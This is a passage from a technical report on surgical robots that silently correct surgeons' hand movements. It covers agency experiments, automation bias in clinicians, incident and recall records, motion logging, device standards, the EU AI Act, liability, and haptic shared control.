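| Wen and colleagues | Discarded wrong turns | No | Rose at long delays, unchanged at 100 ms |
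| Ueda and colleagues | Shrank tracking errors | No | Rose at 33%, fell below manual control at 95% |
| Coyle's mouse experiment | Improved aim | Yes | Fell at medium and high help |
| Collier and colleagues | Turned the arm toward the goal | Yes | Fell as α rose |

The difference in the table may arise partly because help makes people feel less in control when they know about it, but that probably isn't the whole reason. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which help increased the sense of agency even after the researchers had told people about it.

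The kind of help may matter more. Wen's computer only discarded commands, so the student had asked for every turn the dot made. Collier's software moved the arm in directions that nobody had commanded, so a person who pushed the joystick straight ahead could notice the arm drifting left. Ueda's software also added movement, but the hidden centre of the bar made that movement hard to see.

The tasks also differed in how much people needed help. Wen's students struggled at long delays and did visibly better when the computer intervened. Collier's participants could reach the can at their own pace, so a shorter path may not have felt like much of a success. If they had less success to take credit for, the mismatch between command and movement would matter more.

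A trained surgeon with a fast robot and a sharp picture can predict the tip's movement well, which should make corrections easier to notice, as in Collier's study. But many corrections should be harder to notice because they are silent and help the surgeon reach a difficult goal, as those in Wen's and Ueda's studies did.

Being able to predict a movement can also mislead people about how much of it they control. Fribourg and colleagues had pairs of people share one virtual body, whose hands followed a weighted average of both people's hand movements. Participants generally judged their share of the control fairly well, but they overestimated it when they could anticipate what the body would do. Placing a stitch is similar, since the surgeon knows the arc that the needle should follow and the software uses the same arc.

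### Would a surgeon notice 15 degrees?

Experiments that rotate the visible path of a movement give a rough idea of how much deviation people accept in movements they consider their own. In an experiment by Farrer and others, described by Limerick and colleagues, people moved a cursor with a joystick while the cursor's path deviated from the direction of the hand. When the deviation exceeded 50 degrees, they attributed the movement to somebody else. Fribourg and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment in which a deviation of 22 degrees did not weaken the sense of agency.

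A deviation of 15 degrees is smaller than both. Over a 5 mm movement, it puts the tip 1.3 mm to the side of the intended line, compared with 1.9 mm at 22 degrees and 3.8 mm at 50 degrees. By this standard, a surgeon could well see the tip deviate by 15 degrees and still feel that the movement was their own.

However, a person might see that the cursor is going slightly astray long before they stop feeling that the movement is their own. Neither figure therefore shows that 15 degrees would escape notice, and neither comes from surgeons. Surgeons practise one set of controls for months, so they may predict the tip's path more precisely than the volunteers in these experiments could.

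The image of the surgical site can also make a deviation easier or harder to see. If the tip moves 1.3 mm away from a small artery that the surgeon was aiming for, the surgeon can see the miss without sensing where their hand went, but a correction that brings the tip closer to the artery doesn't look wrong. Errors in the robot's plan are therefore easier to see than its useful corrections, provided that the surgeon can see the right target.

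Surgeons also steer by eye, which can hide the robot's correction from them. To move the tip straight to the right in the blending example, the surgeon has to aim about 19 degrees below the line. A surgeon who makes this adjustment while watching the tip will see a nearly perfect movement. The only remaining evidence of the correction is the odd direction of the surgeon's hand, which the surgeon isn't looking at while watching the screen.

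Collier and colleagues suggest that software could continuously estimate one part of the operator's sense of agency by tracking the angle between the command and the executed motion. In their experiment, large angles mostly went with low ratings. For the surgeon who has compensated, the angle would be 19 degrees even though the tip is going exactly where they want, so it would measure the correction but not how the surgeon felt about it.

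There appears to be no published measurement of how often surgeons notice unannounced corrections on a surgical robot. Ratings of control cannot fill the gap, since people can feel in control while a computer discards their commands. A direct test would add corrections to some movements, leave others alone, and ask after each one whether the robot had changed it. The unaltered movements matter because a suspicious surgeon might report changes everywhere. Psychologists allow for this with a measure called d-prime:

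d′ = z(share of altered movements reported) − z(share of unaltered movements reported)

The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Suppose two surgeons each report a change in 60% of the altered movements, but the first also reports one in 40% of the unaltered movements and the second in only 5%. The first surgeon has a d′ of about 0.5, not far above guessing, and the second has a d′ of about 1.9.

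### Feeling in control and paying attention

Lowering operators' sense of agency would not necessarily help them catch errors. Pagliari and colleagues review evidence that people pay more attention to events they feel they control. Brain signals linked to noticing errors also weaken when the sense of agency weakens.

Designers therefore face an awkward choice. If surgeons still feel in control while the robot helps them, they can't feel that anything has changed. If the help makes them feel like bystanders, they may notice that the robot is acting but watch it less carefully, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Pagliari and colleagues give examples from driving. People using cruise control took longer to brake in an emergency, and drivers whose car reminded them to hold the wheel and watch the road still failed to stop the car from hitting an object.

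Pagliari and colleagues suggest that illusions of control may be useful because they keep operators engaged, but note that creating them deliberately raises ethical questions. One practical objection is that surgeons learn from what they see, so a surgeon who takes credit for a robot's accuracy gets a false idea of how well their hands work without it. Ueda and colleagues ask a related question, whether working with an automated tool overwrites the skill a person had before, but they could not answer it with their experiments. If it does, the surgeon comes to expect the assisted movement, and switching the assistance off creates a correction in the other direction.

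The sense of agency is also a poor guide to how good the help is. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. In half of the trials, a computer chose the key for them, and its accuracy varied from block to block. Participants' sense of agency, measured from the interval estimates of 34 people, varied with the computer's reliability when it displayed its confidence in each choice. Without that display, their sense of agency did not vary with reliability, even though they learned after every trial whether the choice had been right.

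### When people can see the advice and still accept it

If a robot announced every correction, the surgeon would know about each one but would still have to judge whether it was right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it, makes that judgment harder. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, warns that this bias could lead surgeons to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The engineers who checked registrations at Johns Hopkins showed the same bias when they struggled to overrule a network that was wrong.

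*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust. Twelve of the remaining forty were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
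|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time. They could see the advice and were reading a still image. A surgeon would have to judge a correction while operating on moving tissue. But a surgeon gets immediate feedback from the tissue, which a radiologist reading a mammogram does not.

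Surgeons show a similar tendency with written advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study by Leon and others in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex cardiac cases. When they could revise their ratings after seeing experts' answers, they changed 7.57% from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so their first judgements had mostly erred by accepting plausible but wrong reasoning.

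Better interfaces may make people more sceptical of an AI when it performs badly without making them more accurate. In *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, 64 people used either a basic or an enhanced version of an AI decision aid. Both groups trusted the AI equally on the clips where it performed best. On the clips where it performed worst, the group with the enhanced version trusted it less (median score 3.00 against 3.67, p = 0.035) but did not perform significantly better than the other group.

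## What incident reports, motion logs and device rules reveal

No one has published a measurement of how often surgeons notice a robot's corrections, so the next place to look is the records of real operations. The largest collection is MAUDE, the FDA's public database of reports about deaths, injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

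### What 10,624 reports can show

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 for the names of surgical robots and their makers. They found 10,624 reports, 98% of them from manufacturers and distributors. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same years.

Most of the useful information in a report is in free text, so the researchers wrote software to search it for words from prepared lists of instruments, complications and malfunctions. The software used grammatical rules to connect these words and checked for negation, so that "no injury" would not count as an injury. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. A report could fall into more than one category.

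| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% |
| Video problems | 275 | 2.6% |
| Other malfunctions | 5,092 | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 8.6% for unintended operation instead of 10.1%. The lower figure appears to come from a neighbouring column of the results, which counts cases where the team switched to a non-robotic technique (93 of 1,078). A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, repeats the 8.6% and renames the category "unintended instrument activation".

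Neither percentage measures how often robots corrected commands. The category includes movements that started without the surgeon's command or would not stop, but also instruments that the system failed to recognise, that did not work, or that stuck open or closed. The system errors are even less useful for estimating unannounced corrections, because in those cases the robot's safety checks detected a problem, produced an error code and stopped normal operation.

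Incident reports lack the information needed to identify a correction, so even better software could not find one. An analyst would need to know how the surgeon's hand moved, how the tip moved and what the surgeon expected, but a report contains only what somebody noticed, remembered and blamed on the device. Nobody has a reason to file a report when a boundary stops a saw in the right place. If a surgeon fails to notice a correction and then nicks an artery, the surgeon may well describe the accident as a slip of the hand. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that events caused by human error are less likely to reach the database. Reporters attributed 29 of the 410 injuries up to 2012 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff, and it is unclear whether any of those mistakes involved an unannounced correction.

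The reports are also far from complete. Reported malfunctions amounted to 0.46% of operations, while hospitals that published their own counts averaged 3%.

### The same reports, sorted differently

The database has grown much larger since 2013. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) counts 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, against an estimated 15.9 million operations. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, including 55 of injuries and 3 of deaths. Reported injuries were about 30 times as frequent with the da Vinci SP, which works through a single incision, as with the X and Xi models. Surgeons use the SP for a different mix of operations and may report problems with a newer machine more readily, so this difference does not mean the SP is 30 times as dangerous.

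Two studies of spine robots show that having more reports does not help identify unexpected movement if the categories leave it out. Kirchner, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, sorted 263 MAUDE reports from August 2017 to November 2021 into eleven types of event. Misplaced screws made up 61.5%, and none of the types was unexpected movement of the robot. Moon, Coccoluto and colleagues (2023) reviewed 236 reports from the same database, from January 2018 to December 2021, and named unexpected movement of the robotic arm as the most frequent type, with 11 reports.

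The two sets of reports must overlap heavily. One team probably classified events mainly by their result and the other by what the machine did. If an arm shifts and a screw ends up in the wrong place, "misplaced screw" and "arm movement" are both correct descriptions.

A more recent analysis attributed 66.4% of reported complications with two spine robots to "precision issues", according to *Spine robots' hidden costs* in Becker's Spine Review. That phrase could cover a poor registration, a drill that slid along the bone or an arm that moved by itself, so the figure doesn't show how often each occurred.

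### Cuts beyond the planned boundary

Reports about bone-cutting robots are more informative, because the surgical plan specifies the result in millimetres and someone can measure the bone afterwards. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) analysed 140 reports lodged from July 2012 to December 2025 about hip and knee replacement systems. Industry submitted 137 of them.

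Forty-five of the reports concerned the Mako, a robotic arm that the surgeon holds and that resists at the boundary of the planned cut. Nine of these described cuts beyond the planned limits, for example 1.5 to 3 mm too deep even though the boundary was active. A misregistered boundary could cause this, but so could a bending blade or a tracker that slips on the bone, and the reports rarely contain enough detail to tell these causes apart.

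Another group of reports concerned an older Zimmer navigation system, which displays measurements but does not move the tool. In eight of the 15 reports, the display disagreed with the actual result and no error message appeared, so a surgeon relying on the screen had no sign that anything was wrong.

In early 2025, eleven reports described a failed warning in the Navio and Cori handheld systems. The software should alert the surgeon when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone and weaken it, but no alert appeared. In one case the surgeon made the cut and had to smooth the bone by hand. Rowe and Rowe found, by reading the descriptions, that all eleven reports involved the same software problem. The official coding spread them over four categories, including "mechanical failure", so a count of the codes would not have shown the pattern.

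Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in 521 American reports from 2017 to 2021. In 18 of them, the reamer, a rotating tool that hollows out the hip socket, ran outside its boundary, and surgeons abandoned the robot in 6 of these cases. In another 12, the robot moved unexpectedly, and surgeons abandoned it in 8. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with surgeons finding unexpected movement more alarming than a failure to stop.

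In *Adverse Events Associated With Robotic-Assisted Joint Arthroplasty* (2022), unexpected arm movement was the most common complaint for knee replacement, with 59 of 204 reports. Calling a movement "unexpected" doesn't identify its cause. A surgeon could be as surprised by an arm that correctly follows a shift in the patient's leg as by an arm with a faulty motor.

### Faults that resemble corrections

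Recalls describe causes more precisely than incident reports do, because the manufacturer has usually investigated the problem. The FDA also counts repairs and software updates done at the hospital as recalls, so a recalled robot may stay in the operating room. All the FDA recalls below are Class 2, the middle of three levels, which covers problems that may cause temporary or reversible harm or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm.

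Incident reports mostly concern faults. A fault can make the robot move differently than the surgeon expects, as a boundary or a guide can, but the designers did not intend the fault.

The clearest example is the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Patient Side Manipulator* (2013), which covered 1,386 units on da Vinci S, Si and Si-e systems. Friction inside certain arms could make an instrument stall while the surgeon's hand kept moving. The surgeon felt resistance in the hand control, and if they pushed through it, the instrument could "suddenly catch-up" to the hand's position. At 3:1 scaling, 15 mm of hand movement during the stall would make the tip jump 5 mm.

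The surgeon therefore had two clues, the resistance and the stationary tip, but a collision between two arms would also explain both. Pushing harder, the natural response to resistance, made the jump larger. The FDA lists device design as the cause.

A newer model also had a friction problem. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Xi Surgical System, IS4000* (2020) covered 270 arms on 100 systems whose instruments could move sluggishly or jerkily. Intuitive told surgeons to call for help if they felt significant resistance with no interference between arms or instruments, so surgeons had to rule out a collision themselves before suspecting a fault.

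The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci SP surgical system* (2020) describes a software fault that could make the instrument tips and camera vibrate. It occurred only when the surgeon was using Adjust Mode, the arm was near its vertical limit, and the surgeon kept pushing against the force feedback in the hand control. The surgeon would feel the intended force feedback while seeing an unintended vibration, which might move the whole picture because the camera could shake too. The surgeon could stop the vibration by easing off, releasing the pedal, lifting their head out of the viewer or pressing the emergency stop. The recall involved only 17 systems.

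In a third kind of fault, the instrument follows the hand correctly but the surgeon cannot see it. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000* (2026) concerns 47 da Vinci 5 viewer displays with outdated software. If one display fails, the surgeon loses depth perception. If both fail, the surgeon sees nothing, yet the instruments stay active with no automatic stop. The robot does not alter the surgeon's commands in this case, but the surgeon has lost the main way of noticing if it did.

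Another da Vinci 5 fault affected the foot pedals. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2025) covers 439 units in which a spring could fail and leave a pedal pressed. The signs a surgeon would notice depend on which pedal sticks. If the clutch stuck, for instance, the instruments would stay still while the surgeon's hands moved.

Surgeons using the da Vinci 5 get a clearer explanation when the console's viewer and armrests stop adjusting than surgeons using the older models got when an instrument stalled. If a damaged connector causes the console fault, the system gives a numbered error and a message saying what no longer works. The FDA's other *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2025) quotes the message in full.

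Signals can also fail before the robot reaches the surgeon. Intuitive introduced a test after 2022 to find arms with bent drive screws, but the software did not show service technicians whether an arm had passed. Arms that failed stayed in use, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026). In another recall, MedTech Dive reports that the da Vinci system indicated that a stapler had finished firing when some staple lines were incomplete.

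Zimmer Biomet's Rosa robots, which are outside the da Vinci family, had a problem close to an unwanted correction by the robot itself. In 2017, the company warned that an imperfect mathematical model could cause the robots to automatically feed the arm's current position back in as the planned path. The arm might then fail to reach the position the surgeon wanted. BioSpace's *Zimmer Biomet warns on movement issue for its Rosa surgical robotic platforms* reports that the danger arose during small adjustments in brain surgery, with an instrument already inside the patient.

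Motion faults like these cause a minority of recalls. Most of Beudamed's entries for this class of robot since late 2024 concern frayed or broken cables in reusable instruments.

### What a log would have to contain

A motion log could supply information that incident reports lack. In the earlier example, a surgeon moves a hand 15 mm at 3:1 scaling, which should move the tip 5 mm, but the tip stops after 4 mm. Each additional kind of record would show something more about what happened.

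| Record | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|
| Video | The tip moved about 4 mm and stopped |
| Hand movement | The hand moved 15 mm |
| Scaling ratio and clutch state | The tip should have moved 5 mm |
| Active mode and reason for the stop | A boundary stopped the tip, not a joint limit |
| Plan and registration | Where the software had placed the boundary |

The log also needs the target that the software sent to the arm, because it separates an intended correction from a fault:

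correction = (target − expected motion) + (executed motion − target)

The first bracket is the software's change to the command, and the second is how far the arm missed the software's target. At a boundary, the target is 4 mm and the arm reaches it, so the brackets are −1 and 0. If the arm sticks, the target is 5 mm but the arm stops at 4 mm, so the brackets are 0 and −1. The surgeon sees the same stop in both cases. A reason code alone would not identify the sticking arm, because the software did not stop it.

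All these records need a common clock. If the hand moves at 50 mm a second and the tip at about 17 mm a second, a 60-millisecond timing error between the two recordings would make it look as if the robot had corrected the movement by 1 mm. The log also has to allow for the arm's normal lag.

No log can contain the expected motion, so an investigator would also need the settings from that surgeon's previous operations to check the 5 mm figure. For a robot that blends commands, the investigator would also need the value of α at every moment.

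### What commercial and research systems record

Manufacturers already hold a lot of data. UroToday's *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety* (2025) describes a study of 1,835,192 operations performed with da Vinci X and Xi robots in 2022. The data came from Intuitive's database, which included system alerts, abandoned procedures and conversions to other techniques. In its MAUDE reports, Intuitive also often mentions that its engineers reviewed the robot's logs after a complaint.

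Alerts reveal little about corrections a robot makes without telling the surgeon. Motion data would be better, and commercial robots can produce it. Researchers working with Intuitive have used an additional recorder that captures video and the movements of the hand controls and instruments about 50 times a second. They obtained it through agreements with the company, so a surgeon cannot simply consult it after a difficult case.

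Surgeons have easier access to video. The da Vinci 5's Video Review feature lets them record an operation, bookmark moments and replay them before the operation ends, according to FDA clearance documents reproduced by Innolitics. A replay shows the movement of the instrument tip but not of the surgeon's hand. There appears to be no public description of a commercial log that lets surgeons or hospitals see the active mode and the reason for each change in motion.

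Research platforms provide much more data. In 2014, Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive released JIGSAWS, a set of recordings of eight surgeons suturing, tying knots and passing needles on a da Vinci. Thirty times a second, the recordings capture 76 values for the position, orientation, speed and grip of both hand controls and two instruments. An analyst can therefore compare the surgeon's commands with the instruments' motion, but the data do not include the reason for any difference.

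The da Vinci Research Kit's software can output the arm's target, its measured position, the scaling ratio and the state of the controls while the robot runs. The code is open, so researchers can add a field that records why the robot changed a command. The Raven II also reports desired and actual joint positions.

Motion logs are small enough to store. At four bytes per number, the JIGSAWS variables take about 33 megabytes an hour. Recording them 1,000 times a second, near the top speed of a robot's control loop, would take about 1.1 gigabytes an hour, which is comparable to video. In 2016, Alemzadeh and colleagues called for better logging of incidents. The harder questions are who may read the log and whether it could be used against the surgeon.

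### What device standards require the surgeon to see

The main international standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019 and amended in 2023. It adds robot-specific requirements to IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical devices. Both rely heavily on risk management, in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, such as unwanted movement, and shows that its design reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

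A central idea in the standard is "essential performance", a clinical function whose loss or degradation beyond limits the manufacturer sets would create an unacceptable risk. If a robot is meant to stop at a boundary, stopping there is correct performance, and it does not necessarily count as a failure if the surgeon does not know why the tip stopped.

The usability standard, IEC 62366-1, requires manufacturers to describe who will use the device, identify mistakes that could cause harm, and test whether users can operate it safely. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, which is not legally binding, describes a similar process. It recommends that manufacturers consider what users perceive, how they interpret it and what they then do. It also recommends testing "critical tasks", those where an error could cause serious harm, with at least 15 people from each distinct user group.

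These rules could lead a manufacturer to show surgeons when the robot has corrected their movements. If surgeons in a test mistook a boundary for a jammed arm and pushed harder, the manufacturer would have to address that risk, perhaps by adding an icon or a vibration, or by changing the boundary or the training. Testers can find this problem only if they have the robot change a surgeon's movement and then ask what the surgeon thought had happened.

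IEC 60601-1-8 ranks alarms by how serious the possible harm is and how soon it could occur, and specifies how the sounds and lights for each rank should differ. An alarm is for a hazard that needs the operator's attention or response. A tremor filter that works properly creates no such hazard, and an alarm for every filtered movement would sound continuously.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which apply to "high-risk" AI systems, come closer to requiring transparency in this report's sense. A medical AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the device needs approval from an independent body, as surgical robots generally do.

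Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its deployer, normally the hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe its abilities, limits and known risks, and how people can oversee it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system during use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Article 12 requires automatic logging of events that help identify risks, but it does not require a record of hand and tip movements.

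Article 14 supports a strong argument for showing α on a robot that blends commands, because a surgeon can hardly detect unexpected behaviour if the same tip movement could come from a robot share of 0.2 or 0.8. A manufacturer could still argue that a general status light, good training and a stop button are enough, as the text does not specify which approach to use.

Many of the corrections in today's robots probably fall outside the Act. It defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A fixed 3:1 ratio, a tremor filter or a boundary drawn by a surgeon would not normally qualify as AI, but a neural network that sets α would.

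As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind makers of surgical robots. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied them to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027, a year later than most of its other rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Robots on the market before the deadline must comply only if their design later changes significantly. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed to stop applying these requirements directly to medical devices and to rely on device law instead.

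| Rule | What it asks for | Must each correction be disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Control of the risks of robotic surgical equipment | No general duty |
| IEC 62366-1 and FDA guidance | Evidence that users can work safely | Only if the risk analysis leads there |
| IEC 60601-1-8 | Suitable alarms for hazards | Only if the correction signals a hazard |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Interpretable output and effective oversight | Not explicitly, and not yet in force for surgical robots |

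None of these rules appears to require a robot to tell the surgeon about each correction. That is sensible for scaling and smoothing, which act continuously, but harder to defend for a guide that pulls the instrument tip to one side only near a certain vessel.

### Who is responsible for a shared movement?

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci X and Da Vinci Xi* (2026) warns that the instrument tip may move imprecisely or unintentionally if all six screws in part of the arm break, so some movements may not be the surgeon's own. Surgeons are traditionally seen as the source of the robot's movements because they choose the robot, approve the plan, watch the instrument and can stop it. Product descriptions reinforce this view. The FDA's 2026 recall notices for the X and Xi, including this one, describe systems in which "instruments motion precisely tracks the motion inputs from the hand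 controls".

The objection is that people can fairly answer only for what they could have known and prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term could clearly apply to a surgeon whose robot steers the tip without any signal. It could also apply, though less obviously, to a surgeon affected by the 2013 friction fault. The surgeon did push through the resistance, but the arm's design created it, and the surgeon had no warning that pushing would make the tip jump.

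Responsibility does not follow the blending weight, so an α of 0.4 does not make a robot 40% responsible. In the earlier example of the blood vessel, the surgeon's route and the robot's were both safe, and only their average was dangerous. The decision to average them belonged to whoever designed the blending, and perhaps to the hospital that put the system into use without explaining it, rather than to the surgeon or, in any useful sense, the robot.

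Courts have mostly faced simpler cases, and much of the difficulty has been with evidence. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a patient sued after a da Vinci displayed error messages during his prostate operation and the team had to finish without it. He lost in 2009, and again on appeal in 2010, because he had no expert evidence that a defect in the robot had caused his injuries. Everyone in that case knew the robot had malfunctioned, but a patient harmed by an unannounced correction would first have to show that the robot had made one.

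Manufacturers may also have a duty to warn others besides the surgeon. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, because the hospital decides who may use it and what training they need.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive should make the evidence easier to obtain. It covers software as well as hardware, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person with a plausible claim, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. For a surgical robot, that evidence could include motion logs. But a court can only order disclosure of records that exist, and a log that omits the software's target or the reason for a stop would still not separate the surgeon's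 movement from the robot's correction.

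## Making corrections felt through the hand controls

Surgeons can use a motion log to understand a correction only after the operation. The hand controls are an obvious place to signal one as it happens. Under haptic shared control, the robot pushes the hand controls toward the movement it has calculated. The instrument follows the surgeon's hand, and the robot does not alter the command on its way there. The surgeon can go along with the push or resist it. A push can also be quicker to act on than a picture, because people can respond to it by reflex (van den Berg, 2019, *Visual cues for haptic shared control*).

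### The same movement, blended or felt

The simplest guidance behaves like a spring between the surgeon's hand and the place where the robot would like the hand to be:

guidance force = stiffness × (preferred hand position − actual hand position)

In the main blending example, the surgeon moved a hand 15 mm to the right at 3:1 scaling, and the robot's command would have moved the tip (4, 3) mm. The hand would have to move (12, 9) mm to produce that tip movement. Suppose the guidance has a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per millimetre. The surgeon's arm also acts roughly like a spring, holding its intended course with a stiffness of, say, 0.3 newtons per millimetre.

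| Step | Blending in software (α = 0.4) | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon aims for | (15, 0) mm | (15, 0) mm |
| Robot acts on | The command, after it leaves the hand | The hand itself |
| Hand ends at | (15, 0) mm | (13.8, 3.6) mm |
| Tip ends at | (4.6, 1.2) mm | (4.6, 1.2) mm |
| Surgeon feels | Nothing | 1.1 N, mostly upward |

The tip makes the same movement with blending as with haptic shared control, but with blending it departs from the hand's path. With haptic shared control, the tip goes exactly where the hand does, so there is no correction under this report's definition. The surgeon can feel the robot influencing the command itself.

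The surgeon also decides how much influence the robot has:

robot's share = guidance stiffness / (guidance stiffness + arm stiffness)

Here the share is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If the surgeon tenses the arm to a stiffness of 1.8 newtons per millimetre, the share falls to 0.1 and the tip goes only 3.5 degrees off the line. In a blending system, holding the controls more firmly has no such effect unless the software is designed to respond to grip.

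The weakness of this arrangement is that the force reflects how far the surgeon's hand is from the robot's target position, not how much the robot has changed the surgeon's movement. It is largest when the surgeon resists and disappears when the hand reaches the target. A surgeon with a relaxed arm could be guided nearly all the way there and feel very little.

### Choosing the stiffness

The table uses the same movement and the same arm stiffness of 0.3 newtons per millimetre, with three illustrative settings for the guidance.

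| Guidance stiffness (N/mm) | Hand pushed aside (mm) | Force felt (N) | Force needed to stay on the surgeon's own line (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 2.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 26 |

At the lowest setting, the surgeon could easily mistake the push for friction in the controls. At the highest, the surgeon would need the force it takes to lift 2.6 kg to stay on course, so the freedom to resist is mostly theoretical.

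A designer can cap the force on the hand controls so that the surgeon can always overpower it. But once the force reaches the cap, it stops growing, so the surgeon can't feel whether the mismatch is 10 mm or 30 mm. No single stiffness suits every surgeon, because a setting that gently guides a surgeon with a firm grip may move the hand of one with a loose grip.

### Why delay makes force feedback unstable

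In the 1950s, Raymond Goertz built pairs of mechanically linked arms for handling radioactive material. Operators felt forces through the linkage. According to Selvaggio's *Shared Control Telerobotic Methods for Industrial and Surgical Robotic Systems*, electrical connections allowed greater distances but added delay, which became the main obstacle to a stable sense of touch.

Suppose a boundary pushes back with 2 newtons for every millimetre the hand moves past it, the hand moves at 50 mm a second, and the force arrives 20 milliseconds late. The force then matches where the hand was 1 mm earlier in its path, so it is up to 2 newtons too weak on the way in and up to 2 newtons too strong on the way out. If the surgeon pushes 2 mm past the boundary and comes straight back, the hand puts in 1 millijoule of energy and gets 7 back. Without the delay, both figures would be 4. The extra energy throws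 the hand outward, the surgeon pushes back in, and the controls can start to shake.

For short delays, the force is approximately

force felt ≈ stiffness × depth − stiffness × delay × inward speed

The second term helps the hand along in whichever direction it is already moving, which is the opposite of friction. Damping, a resistance proportional to speed, can cancel it if

damping > stiffness × delay

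With damping of 2 newton-seconds per metre, this rule limits stiffness to 2 newtons per millimetre at a delay of 1 millisecond and 0.1 newtons per millimetre at 20 milliseconds. At 155 milliseconds, the delay in the first transatlantic operation, the limit is 0.013 newtons per millimetre, which is too soft for anyone to feel. The rule is approximate because the surgeon's hand also adds damping, but it explains why engineers update force feedback about 1,000 times a second.

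The console can calculate guidance without using the network if it has the hand's position and a stored copy of the path. That copy may be out of date if the tissue has moved. Forces measured at the instrument still have to travel over the network to reach the console.

Software can also limit the energy directly. Selvaggio used "energy tanks" on a da Vinci Research Kit. An energy tank tracks how much energy the controller may still add, and the software restricts the controller when little remains. This keeps the robot stable, but a surgeon might then feel guidance weaken for a reason unrelated to the operation.

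### Feeling a correction that the robot makes anyway

Pure haptic guidance leaves the final decision to the surgeon, which is unsuitable if the robot must enforce a limit. In 2021, Zhang, Tron and Khurshid combined the two approaches in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*. Their software replaced an unsafe command with the closest safe one and also pushed on the operator's hand:

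force = gain × (safe command − human command)

The force is proportional to the software's change to the command, so the surgeon can feel both the correction and its direction. Wang's magnetic robot worked in nearly the opposite way, with a guiding force that weakened as the robot's share of control grew.

Twelve people flew a simulated drone on a search-and-rescue task under four conditions: no help, force guidance alone, changes to their commands that they couldn't feel, and changes they could feel through the hand controls. Adding force to the command changes improved agreement between person and robot, and the combined method improved performance and satisfaction.

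The result is encouraging, but agreement between the operator's command and the safe command doesn't show that the operator understood the correction. A force that pushes the hand toward the safe command will bring the two closer together even if the operator has no idea why. The experiment also involved a drone rather than a surgical instrument, and only one source of force, while a surgeon may feel forces from several.

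### One push, several possible causes

Motors in the hand controls can produce only one total force at a time:

force felt = tissue force + boundary force + guidance force + drag

A surgeon who feels a force of 2 newtons to the left cannot tell how much of the force comes from each source. The instrument tip may be pressing on tissue, or it may have met a software boundary in open space. The force may also come from an arm limit or a fault. In one mode, the da Vinci SP already pushes back through the hand controls near an arm limit, and the 2013 friction fault also felt like resistance.

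Forces from the tissue and the guidance can also cancel each other. If the tissue pushes the hand 1 newton to the right and the guidance pulls it 1 newton to the left, the surgeon feels nothing even though the instrument is pressing on the tissue. For a surgeon who has learned to judge tissue by feel, this could be worse than having no force feedback at all.

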